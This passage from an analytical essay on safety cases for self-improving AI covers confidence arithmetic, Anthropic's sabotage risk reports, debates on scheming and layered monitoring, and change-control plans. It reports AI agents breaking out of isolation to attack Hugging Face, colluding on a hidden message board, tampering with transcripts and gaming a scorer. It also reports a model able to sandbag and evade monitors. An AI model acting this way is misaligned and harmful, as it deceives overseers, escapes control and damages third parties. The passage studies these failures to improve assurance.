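Even so, 23% is a great deal of doubt to attach to a limit of one in ten thousand. Suppose that the risk of harm is 1% when the argument fails. By the rule that Ord and colleagues gave for flawed arguments, the total is then at most about

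0.77 × 0.0001 + 0.23 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0024

which is 24 times the limit in the top claim.

A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of harm above a certain size is below some percentage. If the hospital raised its limit to one in a thousand, the million simulated days would support the second sub-claim much more strongly. But the doubts about an unusual month and about behaviour outside the simulator would stay the same, and those two alone keep the guaranteed confidence at or below 85%.

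The structure of the argument can help more. Suppose the hospital has three separate arguments for safety, one from inability, one from trustworthiness and one from control, and any one of them would be enough. If each has a confidence of 0.90 and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − 0.10³ = 0.999

But suppose that 5 points of each argument's 10% doubt come from a single mistake that would defeat all three, such as a wrong list of what the program has access to. The combined confidence then falls to just under 95%. Overlapping doubts lower the combined confidence here because any one of the arguments would be enough, whereas they raise it when a case needs all of its sub-claims to be true.

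### Where the figures come from

Somebody has to supply the numbers for all of these calculations. Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. They give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. If the records show that such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next one.

The forecaster's 95% comes from counting how many past forecasts were right. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, such as several hundred safety cases about goal drift, all held with 90% confidence, that could be checked to see whether about nine in ten were correct. An engineer who assigns 0.90 to a sub-claim is stating a belief. The 0.77 is the product of several such beliefs, so it is also a judgement, even though the arithmetic is exact. It would be wrong to read it as a measured failure rate or to compare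 it with one as if both had the same standing.

One way to improve such judgements is the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, read one another's reasoning and then revise their figures. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts, so that other people can rerun the procedure and read all the reasoning. The estimates could still be wrong, because models trained on much the same text may make the same errors and agree on a wrong figure every time.

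Organised challenge looks more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people, some from outside the company, specifically to find defeaters. The developer would first address those that could lower confidence most or break the argument's logic, considering how likely each is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve. A challenger might point out to the hospital that its simulator contains no messages, which would matter far more than whether a sub-claim deserved 0.90 or 0.92. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt led to better safety cases.

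### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published the first full safety case about a real model's own misconduct. Anthropic (2025) examined Claude Opus 4, then several months old, for *sabotage risk*, the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded cases where people with bad intentions play the central part. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes a six-month effort that involved talking to hundreds of people and produced about 60 pages. Most of the recent work had gone into finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond.

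The team had planned to make three largely independent arguments, based on the model's limited capabilities, its good intentions and the company's control over it. Any one of them was meant to be enough, as in the hospital's case, but Bowman explains why none could stand alone. Without monitoring, current models are capable enough to do real harm in simple ways. Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that an unusual situation might make a model act out of character. No leading company has all the infrastructure that a convincing control argument would need.

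Anthropic instead defended many smaller claims and applied them to nine pathways to catastrophe. Much of its argument relied on three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent action, it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions. In one test of concealment, the model had to complete a harmful side task without getting caught. When it reasoned at length first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have drawn out more skill, and that some of the training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning.

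In the pathway closest to self-modification, Opus 4 would help produce training data for its successors and slip in examples that give them a goal of its choosing. It would have to insert enough bad data to change the successor while keeping the individual examples and the total amount inconspicuous. Anthropic relied mainly on having seen essentially no sign that the model had a motive to do this. It rated its monitoring as only a moderate safeguard here because its automatic filters covered much, but not all, of the training data.

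Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no number because, it said, the pathways were not understood well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. It also called its findings on capabilities, alignment and safeguards all "load-bearing", and warned that a substantial change in any one could raise the risk substantially. The argument therefore seems to need all three findings, whereas the team had planned three separate arguments, any one of which would be enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each finding deserved a confidence of 0.90 and they were independent, the original plan would have given 99.9%, while an argument that needs all three gives 73%. The gap suggests how much confidence the team lost by giving up the original plan.

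Anthropic also listed findings that would undermine the case, in effect publishing possible defeaters in advance. One would be a model passing an alignment audit and then attempting something unexpected and seriously harmful. Another would be a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. Nearly any newly trained model would also need new checks, because even a little extra training can change how a model behaves. Anthropic judged that the case covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

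An internal team and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the work with access to additional evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that both endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Their agreement is some reassurance, but less than two independent studies would provide, because both were judging an argument Anthropic had written and relied on information Anthropic held. Nothing depended on the result either, because Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which the company's policy would have required such a case.

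### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic then committed to similar reports for every model that advances the frontier. In February 2026 it again found the risk "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, covered sabotage alongside other dangers. Its argument about sabotage drew first on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then on alignment tests. This gives development a little of the attention that Feakins and colleagues want.

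Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring system to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component, not the whole system. The company later described the risk from its models of this period as still "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

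The labels are also easy to mix up. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, the summary of the accompanying document gave the alignment risk as "low" (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 June the company corrected this to "very low", to match the main text. With numbers, readers could at least have seen how much the correction changed the estimate.

In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, an older model it had already rated "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid writing a full case for every release, but any mistake in the older model's rating carries over to the new one.

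Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new assessment covered Mythos 5, so it casts some doubt on the rating that Opus 5 had inherited from the same underlying model.

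The August assessment has more structure than the pilot. Anthropic divided misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown kinds that would appear only in certain contexts. For each, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would stop the harm. In principle, the risk is the product of these factors. But the factors have ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied and don't show whether a rise from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times.

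Many of the claims in that assessment also depend on the central claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If this is true, the absence of any sign of hidden misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Several of the other claims would lose their support at once if it were false, so adding more claims of the same kind would do little to raise overall confidence.

None of these overall ratings is a numerical probability. That is more honest than an invented figure, but nobody can add up verbal ratings to find the cumulative risk over many versions, or compare them with a limit such as the 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' illustration.

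### Arguing for safety

Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because Bowman and colleagues wanted to describe the existing level of risk. They thought "safety case" might imply that they had met a level set in advance. Bowman added that in other fields "safety case" suggests rigorous methods built on decades of statistics about failures, which AI safety does not have.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had argued for the same choice on different grounds. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he warned that publishing only safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", because people whose task is to argue that a model is safe are less likely to look for evidence that it isn't. He expected companies to produce bad safety cases, and doubted that pointing out their flaws would be enough to prompt strong action. He preferred a report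 that collects the evidence both for and against a model's safety, and allowed that it might contain a safety case together with criticism of it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to safety cases done badly. Engineers call it "paper safety" when documents merely rubber-stamp a decision. A good safety case grows out of a systematic search for hazards throughout development. This describes the method fairly, but the incentive that worries Greenblatt remains, because the company that searches for hazards also wants to release the model.

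Calling the document something other than a safety case does not remove the incentive either. The report on Opus 4.6 is introduced, as a safety case would be, as an argument that the model "does not pose a significant risk". Outside challengers with access to the evidence are a better protection than a different name.

### How much assurance is within reach

Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make a strong enough case for much more powerful systems. His standard is a total existential risk of no more than about 0.25% over a company's lifetime, and he would prefer to apply the limit to the whole industry. This is effectively an error budget. A company that divided it equally among 25 models could allow each only 0.01%. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at intellectual work, Greenblatt thinks there is a less than 20% chance that they will be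 able to make a strong enough case for it.

One of his reasons is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states. The other is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks it quite possible that such systems would scheme. If all the evidence turned out favourable, which he thinks about 15% likely, he might lower his estimate of scheming to around 3%. The company would still have to reduce the risk twelvefold to reach 0.25%, for instance by showing that it could control a scheming model. He gives a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction by such means would be infeasible without crippling costs.

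He also distinguishes the chance that a system is safe from the chance of becoming very confident that it is, a distinction that applies to every figure in a safety case. The first may be 80% while the second is almost zero. The hospital could be in that position if version 41 has good goals but the engineers have no test that would tell it apart from a version that only appears to have them.

Greenblatt's numbers are personal guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probability of scheming. Someone who started out thinking scheming very unlikely would need much less evidence. He does not expect companies to stop when they cannot make a safety case. He thinks a company that paused for several years would lose its place at the frontier, and that a more responsible company might do more good by continuing.

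Joshua Clymer, lead author on *Safety Cases*, is more hopeful. He thinks a developer with a couple of years for careful research could be more than 90% confident that even a superintelligent system was safe. People would start with a system they had good reason to trust on certain tasks, including building a more capable successor and judging whether it was safe. The successor would then do the same for the next system, and so on. This is close to what the early researchers wanted from a self-improving system, but it relies on justified trust instead of proof.

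The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Clymer does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level dangers within the next five years, and 90% confidence leaves a 10% doubt, which is forty times Greenblatt's limit. Even 90% is hard to reach across a chain of handovers. If there were ten handovers and the doubts about them were independent, people would need about 99% confidence in each one. For the later handovers, that confidence would come mostly from the AI systems' own judgement.

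## Monitoring for drift and limiting its effects

A developer who cannot show that a system's goals will stay the same can instead argue that people would notice goal drift and stop it before it did serious harm. Even if the hospital's engineers cannot tell what version 41 is pursuing, they can have a nurse review each day's schedule, compare the program's waiting times with the doctors' referral dates, and keep version 39 ready to take over.

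The new claim fails only if three things happen together:

P(irreversible harm) = P(drift) × P(missed, given drift) × P(irreversible harm, given a miss)

"Missed" has to include drift that people notice too late or notice but do nothing about. Suppose that over a year the hospital's program has a 10% chance of drifting, the staff have a 5% chance of missing the drift if it happens, and a miss has a 20% chance of leading to irreversible harm. The risk of such harm that year is then 0.1%.

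### What engineers can measure

The chance of drift is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because the limits on all testing of goals apply to it. The engineers can avoid estimating it by assuming that drift is certain. This raises the risk in the example to 5% × 20% = 1%, but the argument no longer depends on anyone's judgment of the program's goals.

Engineers can partly measure the chance of a miss by planting bad decisions among the real ones and counting how many the staff catch. If the staff catch all 300 planted cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. That bound covers only the kinds of drift that engineers thought to plant. It also assumes that staff take a real alarm as seriously as a drill. An automatic check that wrongly objects to 5% of good schedules would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff who are used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss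 a real one.

The chance that a miss leads to irreversible harm depends largely on what the engineers let the program do. If a doctor has to confirm every cancellation, a drifted program can do less damage before anyone notices. The engineers can also rehearse the return to version 39 and time it. What matters is whether

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Developers can measure their response time in a drill, but they have to estimate how quickly an unfamiliar kind of drift would do lasting harm. Self-modification makes recovery harder because a drifted version may already have written its successor or left records that later versions learn from. Restoring the old code would not remove that successor or those records.

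### Two monitors that each miss 5%

A second monitor should lower the chance of a miss. Suppose the nurse and the automatic check each miss 5% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases, or one in 400. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause they share. Both might rely on the program's own list of patients, so that neither notices when somebody is missing from it. These shared misses make up 0.5% of all cases. The remaining 4.5% are still independent, so the total is about

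0.005 + 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 0.7%

This is nearly three times the first figure, although each monitor is as good as before. A third monitor that missed 5% would bring the figure for independent monitors down to about 0.01%. If the added monitors relied on the same list, the total would stay above 0.5% however many the hospital added. This is a common-cause failure, like the one Littlewood and Rushby allowed for in a reactor's two shutdown systems.

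Even the 0.7% figure depends on drift producing a random selection of cases for the monitors. A capable system that anticipates its monitors might misbehave only when it expects all of them to miss it, which would correlate their failures even if they share no equipment or staff. If it can identify such an occasion 2% of the time, the joint miss rate is about 2.2%, even if the monitors are otherwise independent. The planted cases would not reveal this because the engineers, not the system, chose them.

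Something similar can happen without any anticipation. If the engineers keep whichever versions raise the fewest alarms, they favour good behaviour and also any bad behaviour that the monitors overlook. The more versions they try, the more chances they have to select one whose bad behaviour all the monitors miss.

### The 2013 dispute over layers

In an early 2013 debate on the forum LessWrong about the value of imperfect safety layers, Yudkowsky accepted two kinds of monitoring. Code could stop the system if it detected a specified warning sign, such as the system beginning to search for ways to deceive its programmers. People could also watch for signs that nobody yet knew how to specify. He called these measures "fallback strategies rather than core strategies", useful because they might show that a design was failing while its developers could still abandon it. He objected to developers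 who planned to detect a problem, correct it and declare the AI back on track.

The risk of missing a drift depends heavily on how developers respond to alarms. Suppose a design drifts from time to time and the monitors catch 95% of drifts. If the developers abandon the design at the first alarm, there is a 5% chance that they miss a drift before they stop. If they repair the system and carry on, every new drift brings another 5% chance. The chance that they have missed at least one is just over 50% after 14 drifts and about 90% after 45.

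Yudkowsky's second argument applies specifically to self-modifying systems. A monitor written as code has to survive the system's rewrites, and the system will preserve it only if being suspended and examined serves its own goals better than carrying on. He considered designing such goals a hard open problem. The monitor therefore depends on the system's goals, and could disappear in the kind of drift it was supposed to detect.

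One critic answered that several layers are used because any one of them can fail, and that an AI that has to defeat two layers cannot be more likely to succeed than one that has to defeat only one of them. The critic allowed for two exceptions, layers that always fail together and layers that weaken one another. An opponent replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that people had not imagined, so the layers would almost certainly fail together. The critic thought this ascribed magical powers to the AI.

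The critics' best argument is that proofs also need to be backed by other layers of protection. A cryptography researcher in the discussion recalled a theorem from a major journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. Under the rule that Ord and colleagues gave for flawed arguments, most of the risk comes from mistakes like this, and monitoring and confinement might limit the damage. A colleague of Yudkowsky's agreed that several layers would be necessary, because complete proofs of safety were impossible. Another participant suggested there might be a period when AI was powerful but not yet superhuman. Layers might hold during that period while others finished a design that people could trust.

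One participant pointed out that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Layers can make a system with badly designed goals safer, but still not safe enough to justify building it. The critics were right that another layer usually helps, but Yudkowsky's warning about repeated repair still applies. How much the layers help depends on how often they fail together, and in 2013 nobody had much evidence about that for capable AI.

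### What monitoring caught in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the agents in environments meant to be isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

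In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
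| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded a shared service, where responders found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service with new restrictions and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | On 20 July, staff connected the agents with the Hugging Face attack |

The monitors raised alarms, but much of the failure came afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A test that counted only alarms would have scored 27 June as a success, even though the alarms did not prevent harm.

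The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents triggered it by targeting OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in that attack. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had its own staff and records, so it did not share OpenAI's blind spots. But it was also the victim, and its monitoring stopped the attack only after agents had got in.

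The shared service supplied OpenAI's agents with software so that they would not need direct internet access, but this safeguard became their main route out. This is close to the critic's second exception, where one layer weakens another. OpenAI concluded that it needs multiple overlapping controls that are independent of one another, and should assume models may attack the controls themselves.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued by default. Pausing within an hour of detection would probably have limited the damage in July, when agents took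 just under 13 hours after first running code at Hugging Face to gain administrative control across several groups of machines.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company reached this conclusion by reconstructing the incident after it knew what to look for. This is reasonable evidence that the system would catch a similar incident, but not that it would catch a different one. METR agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards, so its investigation does not confirm the claim.

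Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords and keys, but nobody can be sure of retrieving the agents' copies of four private code repositories. Rebuilding the shared service in early July had erased the old messages, but within three days agents had found a new way to exchange messages. Those agents were running a model that had been in training while agents were using the earlier message boards, and OpenAI thinks that training had probably made the idea more obvious to them.

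By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of this research model and its derivatives. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to abandon a failing design, although OpenAI abandoned only one family of models, not its general approach to building them.

### Records and readers in common

If several monitors read the same record, a false entry can mislead them all. Investigators also faced this problem of shared causes. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, which made the record of some actions false. The alterations it saw were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

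METR had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Two copies of the same model are also far from being independent monitors. In one case, a copy's summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, and when METR asked a second copy to review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

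### Unauthorised action and goal drift

The incident clearly involved unauthorised action. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no case in which one concluded that it was allowed. Most were apparently trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they believed were impossible.

Demonstrating goal drift would require showing that what the models pursued had moved further from what OpenAI meant them to pursue. METR studied mainly one week of activity and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI did examine training, and found that in one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Some of these shortcuts earned rewards, which reinforced them, so the model's own behaviour helped to shape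 its later versions.

This is the best evidence of drift from the incident, but it has another explanation. The model may have had the wrong goal from the start, which was to get a high score, and training may have only taught it more ways to do that.

Behavior also depended heavily on the situation. The evaluation included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These were about 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise forbidden systems by a factor of more than 100. The same trained model can therefore behave very differently without any drift between versions.

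Some agents knowingly put their own task at risk to gather information for others, and wrote that they wanted to help their peers, so the pursuit of a high score does not fully explain their behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, and they may have carried this habit into situations where nobody had authorised it. METR did not investigate that explanation.

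### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in products, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they concern a kind of failure that the company already knew about.

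At the same time, Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document that accompanied the model as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

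OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when asked, but not whether it evades monitors unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which may largely limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning.

The company considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a flag requires both misbehaviour and a monitor that notices it:

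flags = misbehaviour × share noticed

A falling number of flags is weaker evidence of better alignment when the model has become harder to monitor. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitors noticed half as much of it, flags would also halve. Nothing in OpenAI's overview suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary use, and its other tests support the claim of better alignment.

OpenAI now describes alignment as its primary protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer, which is close to the role Yudkowsky gave monitors in 2013. Worse monitoring can offset the reduction in risk from better alignment. If a new model were half as likely to drift as the last one, but its drift were twice as likely to go unnoticed, the risk of irreversible harm would be the same. The developer would also have less reason to trust its estimate of the drift, because reading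 the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out what it is pursuing.

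## Keeping an assurance argument valid while the system changes

Astra needed its own tests because the results for GPT-5.6 Sol did not apply to it. A system that modifies itself every day cannot go through a full set of new tests after each change, so its engineers will want to reuse evidence about earlier versions.

Sometimes they can. Suppose version 41 of the hospital program makes a harmful decision in at most a share *p* of cases, and version 42 decides differently from version 41 in at most a share *d*. Version 42 can do harm only where version 41 already did or where the two differ, so

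harm rate of version 42 ≤ p + d

Engineers can estimate *d* easily, because a computer can check whether two schedules differ without anybody deciding which is better. If the versions agree on 3,000 random cases, *d* is at most about 0.1%. But every rewrite can add another 0.1%, so after 999 rewrites the limit would be nearly 100%. Comparing each version directly with version 1 avoids this build-up. However, a program has to differ from version 1 to improve on it, and people then have to judge the differences. The bound also covers only cases like those in the comparison, and two versions with different goals may well agree on those cases.

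### Four kinds of change

How much of the other evidence survives depends on what changed. In the hospital, it might look like this:

| Change | Carries over | Needs new evidence | No longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for texting patients | How engineers trained the network | Behaviour with the tool | The old list of what the program could do at worst |
| New parameters, after training on recent admissions | Limits outside the network, such as a doctor's approval of cancellations | Behaviour, and how often monitors notice drift | Proofs about the old parameters |
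| A new training procedure | The same outside limits | How often training produces a bad network | Earlier training runs as a sample of future ones |
| A new evaluator or update rule | Raw records of what each version did | Whether the evaluator measures what the hospital wants | Comparisons between old and new scores |

OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggested that instructions and software can greatly change how the same network behaves, so a new tool or prompt may matter even when the network stays the same. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves some risks unexamined. Adding the texting tool moves the boundary, so an argument that was sound for the old system may leave out every risk from a misleading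 message.

When a model's parameters change, nearly every claim about its behaviour needs testing again. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. In a recent case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Anyone relying on the older model's test results would have missed both problems.

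A new training procedure affects every network it will produce. Engineers also need to know where the training data came from. If version 40 wrote or graded examples for version 41, a fault later found in version 40 casts doubt on version 41 too. OpenAI has proposed that developers be able to trace such uses of a misaligned model and undo their effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

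Changing the evaluator or update rule weakens the assurance argument most, because much of the other evidence depends on it. Suppose the program gets 85% of patients treated on time when the hospital measures waits from referral, and the hospital then starts measuring from booking. The score might rise to 93% although the program hasn't changed. If a later rewrite raises it to 94%, the program has improved by one point on the new measure, not nine. Engineers can compare later versions with earlier ones only if they kept the raw records and can rescore the earlier versions.

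Pu and colleagues warn that changes to an improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno gave the system practice tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a website issues to itself. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. So correcting a faulty evaluator does not necessarily correct the versions it has already shaped.

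Pu and colleagues propose using paired continuations to test whether a new update rule is better. The hospital could let one copy of version 41 continue under the old rule and another under the new one, with the same budget, and have an outside evaluator judge both. Pu and colleagues also found that studies of reused improvement mechanisms focus on capability gains. Far fewer also check whether the system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene.

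### Approving a process of change

If new versions arrive too often for separate approval, a regulator could approve the process that produces them, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does in medical regulation. The agency's 2019 proposal, which Feng and colleagues studied, developed into the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022, and the agency's guidance of December 2024 sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, states what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

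The hospital's plan might allow monthly retraining on recent admissions, with the same inputs and objective, provided that each new version passes a fixed test. Engineers could test this procedure by simulating it many times. If 300 simulated retrainings produced no bad version, the chance of a bad version would be at most about 1% a month. The chance of at least one over a year could still be as high as about 11%, so risk accumulates even when the process has been approved.

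The comparison with medical software fails because a medical manufacturer can describe the changes in advance, whereas a self-improving system is valuable partly because it finds changes that nobody thought of. A plan could instead allow any change that passed certain tests, but the regulator would then depend entirely on those tests, with all the weaknesses of a gate that certifies a declared score. A medical program also has a stated use, and later evidence, such as a biopsy, can often show whether its answer was right, but no comparable check exists for an AI's goals. The plan is therefore a useful precedent for routine retraining, but it gives little help with changes to the evaluator or to the plan itself.

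### Safety cases for training runs

A training run changes a model's parameters repeatedly, so a safety case for the run has to cover models that do not exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

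The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to use of the finished model. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. Another staff member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

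Developers would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if they found a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw. Any argument about a changing system needs to specify when it no longer holds, and this plan does that. But it works only if somebody notices the problem, and a slow change in what a model pursues might never look like a new problem, whereas a newly discovered security flaw is easy to recognise as a reason to stop.

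Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and, under pressure to continue, would probably approve dangerous models.

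OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results is some evidence against such a pessimistic view, but not strong evidence, because a developer can act on a failed test without knowing how to make a convincing case from passed ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Each review approves a model only for its next stage, whereas a medical change control plan authorises a class of future changes.

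### The pace of change

AI systems already do much of the work of developing their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the fourth level, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

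Anthropic produced these figures itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The 26% is a share of work, so it does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of the changes to its successor.

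Human supervision is also limited, because staff cannot read most of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review and passed about 50 of them to people. Since it flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, people saw between one in a million and one in two million by this route. Staff supervise agents in other ways too.

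A careful assessment can take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report took six months for one model, and the company had to assess at least four new models between February and July 2026. A six-month assessment started when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February would have finished after the release of Opus 5. Comparing a new model with an old one, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, is quicker but less independent.

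The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that some risks appear during development. Pauses have been short so far. After an agent got past its network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That may be long enough to close a gap in a network, but it is far too short for another assessment like Anthropic's pilot.

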